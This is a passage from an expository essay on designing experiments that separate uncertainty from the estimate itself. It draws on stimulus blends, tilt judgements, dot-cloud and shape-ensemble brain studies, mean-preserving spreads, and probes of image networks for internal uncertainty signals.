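| 90% | 0.80 | 0.47 bits |

Swapping the ratio of the two classes in a blend can rule out one other explanation for an apparent signal of uncertainty, which is a preference for one class. A blend with 60 per cent cat and one with 60 per cent dog are equally uncertain, so a signal of uncertainty should be the same for both, while a unit that responds to cats should respond more to the first.

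A response that peaks at a 50/50 blend and falls off equally on either side could also come from a unit that responds whenever features of both animals are present. Covering a cat's head, so that the rest of the body could belong to either animal, also makes the class uncertain, but it does so by removing evidence instead of adding conflicting evidence. A unit that responds only to features of both animals together should not respond to this image, whereas a signal of uncertainty should increase.

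The strength of the preference is harder to separate from uncertainty. An experimenter can keep the chosen class fixed by using only blends in which cat leads. But as the entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.47 bits, cat's lead over dog still grows from 0.20 to 0.80, so a unit that measured only this lead would track the entropy perfectly. If the network reports a position between cat and dog instead of a class, the reported value also changes with every step, so the experimenter can set the estimate through the mixing ratio but cannot hold it fixed while uncertainty varies.

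## Can uncertainty be changed while the estimate stays fixed?

Better blends would not separate preference from uncertainty, because there are only two classes. If $p$ is the probability of cat, and the answer counts as 1 for cat and 0 for dog, the variance of the answer is $p(1-p)$. Like the entropy, it can change only if $p$ does. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* gives the same formula for the variance of a gamble with two outcomes.

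Even with two classes, an experimenter can keep uncertainty fixed while the estimate changes. Images with $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.7$ have the same variance, 0.21, but a different class is more probable in each.

A third class gives the experimenter some freedom:

| Cat | Dog | Fox | Cat's lead over the runner-up | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 bits |

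An ideal observer who answers "cat" is right half the time in both cases, but the entropies differ by half a bit. The cases are still not fully matched, because cat ties with dog in one and leads in the other. With more classes, the experimenter could also hold cat's lead constant. If cat has probability 0.5 and dog 0.25, the entropy is 1.5 bits when one other class has the remaining 0.25, and 3.99 bits when 998 classes share it equally.

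Pictures with such exact probabilities are hard to produce. A blend of several animals would look even less like a photograph than a blend of two, and nearly all of the generated animal images with known class probabilities are unambiguous.

### Answers on a scale

Questions with a graded answer, such as how far a line leans, are easier to work with because the centre and width of a bell curve can vary independently. Suppose an observer's four noisy measurements of a line's tilt average 2 degrees clockwise. If the observer knows that single measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the average has an uncertainty of $0.5/\sqrt{4} = 0.25$ degrees. If the standard deviation is 3 degrees, the uncertainty is 1.5 degrees. Under a flat prior, which treats all tilts as equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is 2 degrees in both cases.

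Now suppose the question is only whether the line leans clockwise. With $n$ measurements that average $m$ and scatter by $s$, the probability is

$$P(\text{clockwise}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s/\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Average of the measurements | Scatter of one measurement | Uncertainty about the tilt | Probability of clockwise |
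|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.5° | 0.25° | almost 1 |
| 2° | 3° | 1.5° | 0.91 |
| 0.33° | 0.5° | 0.25° | 0.91 |
| 0° | 0.5° | 0.25° | 0.50 |
| 0° | 3° | 1.5° | 0.50 |

A mean-matched design is a set of inputs with the same estimate but different uncertainty, such as the two cases with an average of 2 degrees. A variance-matched design is a set of inputs with the same uncertainty but different estimates, such as averages of 0 and 2 degrees, each with a scatter of 3.

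The mean-matched pair at 2 degrees has equal tilt estimates but unequal class probabilities. Both class probabilities would be 0.91 if the average tilts were 0.33 and 2 degrees, but then the tilt estimates would differ. Experimenters therefore have to state whether they matched the tilt estimate or the class probability.

When the average tilt is 0 degrees in both cases, the class probability is 50 per cent in both, but uncertainty about the tilt is six times as large in one as in the other. This pair could show which uncertainty an internal signal tracks, since a signal of uncertainty about the tilt should change between the two cases, while a signal of uncertainty about the class should stay the same.

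### Where the idea comes from

The mean-matched design comes from an idea in economics. In *Increasing Risk* (1970), Rothschild and Stiglitz set out to define when one gamble is riskier than another. Their basic step, the mean-preserving spread, moves some probability from the middle of a distribution towards each end, balancing the two moves so that the mean stays the same. For example, 0.2 of the probability could move down by 1 unit and 0.1 could move up by 2 units.

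Machine learning researchers have used the idea to judge measures of uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* lists properties that such measures should have, and two of them correspond to the two designs. A mean-preserving spread should raise the measured epistemic uncertainty, or at least not lower it, and a spread-preserving location shift should leave it unchanged. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) defines such a shift as adding the same constant to every possible value, where each value is a set of class probabilities, such as one ensemble member's prediction.

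Some common measures lack these properties. Suppose the two members of one ensemble give cat probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and those of another give 0.8 and 1.0. The variance is 0.01 in both ensembles, but the disagreement term of the entropy formula is 0.029 bits in the first and 0.108 bits in the second. A researcher who matched images by the entropy formula would therefore not have matched the spread of the predictions. Of three epistemic measures that Toure and Stephens compared, only one stayed the same under a location shift.

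A mean-preserving spread can lower some measures of uncertainty. Suppose tilts of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 degrees are equally probable, and then all the probability moves to the two extremes, half to each. The standard deviation rises from 1.41 to 2 degrees, but the entropy falls from 2.32 bits to 1 because only two candidates remain. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026), which bases its measures on the smallest region that holds a given share of the probability, also reports that some mean-preserving spreads reduce total uncertainty. For bell curves, a larger standard deviation always means a larger entropy, which is one reason to prefer stimuli that produce them.

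### Clouds of dots

Neuroscientists have long varied the spread of evidence separately from its centre. In *Differential representations of prior and likelihood uncertainty in the human brain*, Vilares, Howard and colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains while showing them clouds of dots drawn from a bell curve and asking them to report the curve's centre. According to Walker and colleagues, the spread of the dots was either small or large, and activity in the early visual cortex rose with it.

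*Bayesian accounts of perceptual decisions in the nonclinical continuum of psychosis* describes a task of this kind, in which someone has thrown a coin into a pond and five dots mark the splashes. The dots scatter around the coin with a standard deviation of 6 or 15 per cent of the screen width, so their average misses the coin by about 2.7 or 6.7 per cent. Participants know that the thrower aims at the middle of the screen, and can learn from earlier throws how accurate the thrower is.

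This knowledge is a prior, and it undoes the match between estimates. If throws land around the middle with a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$, and $n$ dots with a scatter of $s$ average $m$, the best guess is

$$\hat{x} = m\,\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + s^2/n}$$

Suppose $\sigma_p$ is 8 per cent of the screen width and the dots average 10 per cent to the right of the middle. The best guess is 9.0 per cent for the narrow cloud and 5.9 per cent for the wide one, because the wide cloud should get less weight. To make both guesses 5.9 per cent, the experimenter would have to centre the narrow cloud at 6.5 per cent instead of 10.

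*Are we really Bayesian?* includes a task without a thrower, in which people mark the centre of five dots. They did this before the coin task because earlier work had found that expectations from the coin task bias later answers. Leaving out the thrower removes the prior but also changes the question. The centre of five visible dots can be calculated exactly, so an ideal observer would be certain of it however widely the dots were scattered, and wider scatter makes the task harder only because human perception has limits.

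In both tasks, the dispersion itself reveals the level of uncertainty. *Overestimation of variability in ensembles of color value and size* cites evidence that people can directly perceive the variability of a set of lines, sizes or facial expressions. The early visual cortex might therefore respond to how far apart the dots are, and not to uncertainty.

Changing the number of dots would separate dispersion from uncertainty. The average of 31 dots with a scatter of 15 per cent is almost exactly as uncertain as the average of five dots with a scatter of 6 per cent. A signal that tracks dispersion would therefore differ between these clouds, while one that tracks uncertainty would stay almost the same. Because a signal could also track the visible number of dots, the experimenter would also need clouds with equal numbers of dots but unequal dispersion.

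### Sets of coloured shapes

*Unreliable Evidence* (Michael, de Gardelle and colleagues, 2013) controlled the average and the spread more tightly. Twenty people in a brain scanner saw rings of eight shapes. Each shape was somewhere between a square and a circle, and its colour was somewhere between blue and red. In some blocks people judged whether the average colour was closer to red or blue, and in others whether the average shape was closer to a circle or a square. Colour and shape each ran from −1 to 1, with the boundary between the two answers at 0.

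The researchers tested two distances between the average and the boundary, each with three standard deviations (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3). They redrew the eight values until the average and standard deviation were within 0.1 per cent of their targets. People were slower and made more mistakes when the average was near the boundary and when the items varied more. Variation in the irrelevant feature had no significant effect on their answers.

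The brain areas responded in different ways:

| Brain area | Average closer to the boundary | Items more varied |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | More active | Less active |
| Inferior parietal cortex | More active | No reliable change |
| Superior parietal cortex | More active | More active |

The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area near the midline at the front of the brain, surprised Michael and colleagues by becoming less active in a condition where people made more errors. Other researchers had linked this area to conflict and likely errors. The decrease remained when the analysis took reaction times into account. If the experiment had varied only the distance from the boundary, the area would have looked like a general detector of uncertainty. But it responded in opposite ways to different sources of uncertainty, so it lacks source invariance.

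Michael and colleagues suggest that the area responds most strongly to items near the boundary. Two items at 0.04 and 0.06 have the same average as two at −0.25 and 0.35, but the first pair is on average 0.05 from the boundary and the second pair 0.30. In the experiment, the items' total distance from the boundary, after a transformation that compressed extreme values, correlated with their variability at 0.87. So even with the average fixed, distance from the boundary could still vary with the spread.

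Using two features also helped to reveal responses to visible variability. One part of the visual cortex responded to variation in colour when colour mattered, but also to variation in the irrelevant feature, so it was probably responding to how mixed the display looked. The other areas in the table did not respond reliably to the irrelevant feature.

Equal averages don't guarantee equal estimates, because people give less weight to unusual items. *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations* calls this robust averaging. Suppose seven items have a value of 0.1 and one has −0.3. Their average is 0.05, but if the outlier counts half as much as each of the others, the estimate is 0.073. Eight items at 0.05 have the same average but would give an estimate of 0.05. Michael and colleagues found this underweighting in their own participants. Symmetrical sets reduce the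 problem, and asking people to report the average on a scale would show whether it remains.

### The same picture every time

Uncertainty can also vary while the picture stays the same, because neurons respond differently each time it is shown. Geurts, Cooke and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective confidence reflects representation of Bayesian probability in cortex*, tested whether confidence follows this variation. People reported the orientation of faint striped patterns and rated how uncertain they were. The researchers used activity in the visual cortex to calculate a probability distribution over orientations for each trial. People reported more uncertainty when this distribution was wider. Walker and colleagues describe an earlier result from the same group, in which people's orientation reports varied more when the distribution was wider.

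If we compare only trials with an identical pattern, differences in image properties such as dispersion, contrast and orientation can't explain the result. Orientation needs this control because people are less certain about oblique lines than about vertical and horizontal ones. Internal causes such as attention could still explain the result, as they could in the experiment with monkeys judging striped patterns.

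Showing a person the same picture on every trial doesn't keep their estimate fixed. The internal noise that changes their uncertainty also changes their answer, so they might report 43 degrees on one trial and 48 on the next. To keep the estimate nearly fixed, the researcher would have to compare only trials with the same picture and nearly the same report.

Another way to change uncertainty while the image stays fixed is to change what the observer expects. Walker and colleagues recommend this because uncertainty depends on the prior as well as the image. They cite a reaching experiment by Dekleva and others that varied both the current cue and the history of earlier cues. Neural activity followed the uncertainty even when either the current cue or the history was fixed.

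Changing the prior usually changes the estimate too, as the coin task showed, but a prior centred on the estimate leaves it unchanged. For the tilt of 2 degrees with an uncertainty of 1.5, an observer who already expected 2 degrees, with the same uncertainty, would still estimate 2 degrees, but the uncertainty would fall to 1.06. The probability of a clockwise tilt would rise from 0.91 to 0.97, although the image is the same.

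### Representing a tilt and representing doubt about it

Even if an experiment with matched estimates finds activity that depends on uncertainty, that activity could still be part of the code for the estimate. In *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) distinguish first-order representations, which concern the outside world, from higher-order representations, which concern other representations. For example, activity that encodes a line's tilt is first-order, while activity that encodes the reliability of that encoded tilt would be higher-order.

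The difference matters because a first-order code can contain uncertainty implicitly. For example, a layer might have one unit for each possible tilt, with each unit's activity proportional to the probability of that tilt. A narrow distribution would activate a few units strongly, and a wide one would activate many units weakly. A probe could calculate the distribution's width from these units, although none of them represents uncertainty itself.

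A mean-matched design cannot distinguish this layer from one that also has a separate unit for uncertainty, because activity changes with the width in both. A variance-matched design can, because if the estimate moves from 0 to 2 degrees while the uncertainty stays at 1.5, different tilt units become active but a separate unit for uncertainty should not change.

Peters and Azimi Asrari further divide higher-order representations into estimates of how noisy the current signal is, expectations about how noisy such signals usually are, and combinations of the two. They describe work by Winter and Peters in which mistaken expectations about noise could explain why people's confidence did not match their accuracy at the centre and edge of the visual field. A classifier trained almost entirely on sharp pictures might similarly underestimate the noise in a grainy one. Its internal signal would then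 be a real but inaccurate estimate of uncertainty, and would fail a test that required exact agreement with an ideal observer.

Decoding a width from activity also doesn't show that the system itself has calculated that width. Azimi Asrari and Peters (2025), in *Characterizing higher-order representations through generative diffusion models explains human decoded neurofeedback performance*, make this criticism of methods that measure uncertainty directly in first-order representations. The criticism is less pressing for the study by Geurts and colleagues, because the decoded width was linked to reported confidence, so something related to it evidently reached the participants' reports.

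### Matched images for a network

The tilt example translates readily into an experiment on an image network:

1. Draw a hidden tilt for each image, then fill the image with short lines whose tilts scatter around it. Vary the hidden tilt, the scatter and the number of lines independently.
2. Train a network to report the hidden tilt on a scale.
3. For testing, choose images for which the ideal observer's estimate is the same but its uncertainty differs, and check that the network's reports agree too.
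4. Train a probe to read the uncertainty from the network's activations at some tilts, then test it at others.
5. Test the probe on pairs with equal uncertainty but different scatter, such as a few similar lines and many varied ones.

The label has to be the hidden tilt. If it were the average tilt of the visible lines, an ideal observer could measure it with no uncertainty, as with the centre of five dots. Training should include all the levels of scatter, so that the most uncertain images are not also the least familiar. Varying the lines' colour, which has no bearing on the answer, could also show whether a probe responds to visible variety in general.

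The prior over hidden tilts affects what the network needs to learn. If all tilts are equally likely and training rewards only accurate reports, the network can do well by averaging the lines, without ever calculating its uncertainty. If most tilts are near vertical, the network has to rely less on the lines when they are widely scattered, so uncertainty becomes useful. But then the researcher has to match images by their calculated estimates, because images with the same average tilt but different scatter no longer have the same best answer.

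The ideal estimate is unknown for photographs, but a researcher could instead look for pairs of pictures that produce the same network output but different amounts of disagreement among people. CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human answers per picture, would be a suitable source. Suppose a network gives the same output for two pictures, including a 90 per cent probability of a cat. Everyone calls the first picture a cat, while 60 per cent of people call the second a cat and 40 per cent a dog. The entropy of the human answers is 0 bits for the first picture and 0.97 bits for the second.

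With 50 answers, a share of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so some pairs will look different only by chance. To guard against this, the researcher can choose the pairs using half of the answers and measure the disagreement using the other half. The two pictures in each pair should also have similar contrast and detail, as in other comparisons of clear and ambiguous photographs.

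If a feature of the network's activity predicts which picture in such a pair people disagree about, the network contains information about ambiguity that its output does not express. A signal that fully determines the output's confidence would be the same in both pictures, so this test could not detect it. To look for a signal that the network does use, researchers should match only the preferred class or the reported tilt and let the stated confidence vary.

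Researchers have run tests close to these designs on artificial networks, but mainly with synthetic tasks. Orhan and Ma varied the reliability of simulated neurons separately from the value they signalled, so the same estimate could come with different uncertainties. Among the studies of image classifiers, the test by Perez-Lebel and colleagues comes closest, because it compares images to which the classifier assigns the same confidence. But it measures accuracy, which also depends on the network's own errors. None of the experiments with corrupted images, blends or morphs described above held the estimate fixed while varying the uncertainty.

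### Is the output really the network's estimate?

Matching images by a network's output assumes that the output is the network's estimate, which a critic could dispute. A network might encode tilts correctly in its middle layers but have an output layer that never gives a value above 2 degrees. Images with tilts of 2 and 5 degrees would then produce the same output and appear matched, but a middle-layer unit whose activity differs between them may simply encode the tilt.

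Walker and colleagues raise the related concern that the visual cortex may represent the strength of certain image elements rather than the orientation the researcher has in mind. Uncertainty about those elements could differ from uncertainty about the orientation, so a researcher who assumes the cortex represents orientation could calculate the wrong uncertainty.

What to match depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the claim is about whether users can rely on a reported tilt, the output is the right thing to match, whatever the middle layers encode. Equal outputs are not enough for a claim about an internal signal. In that case, the researcher can also train a probe to read the tilt from the layer under study and keep only pairs whose probe readings also agree. This would exclude the images at 2 and 5 degrees. A linear probe might miss a more complicated code for tilt, so the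 check is worth repeating with a nonlinear one.

Changing the network's activity directly would provide stronger evidence. Suppose a network has learned the coin task with many combinations of scatter and number of dots, and one of its units seems to encode uncertainty. When five dots average 10 per cent to the right with a scatter of 6 per cent, the correct guess is 9.0 per cent. The researcher replaces the unit's activity with its value for 31 dots that have the same average but a scatter of 15 per cent. If the unit encodes uncertainty, the guess should stay at about 9.0 per cent, because both clouds produce the same uncertainty. If it encodes dispersion, and the network combines this with the number of dots to weigh the evidence, the guess should move towards 5.9 per cent, the correct answer for five dots with a scatter of 15 per cent.
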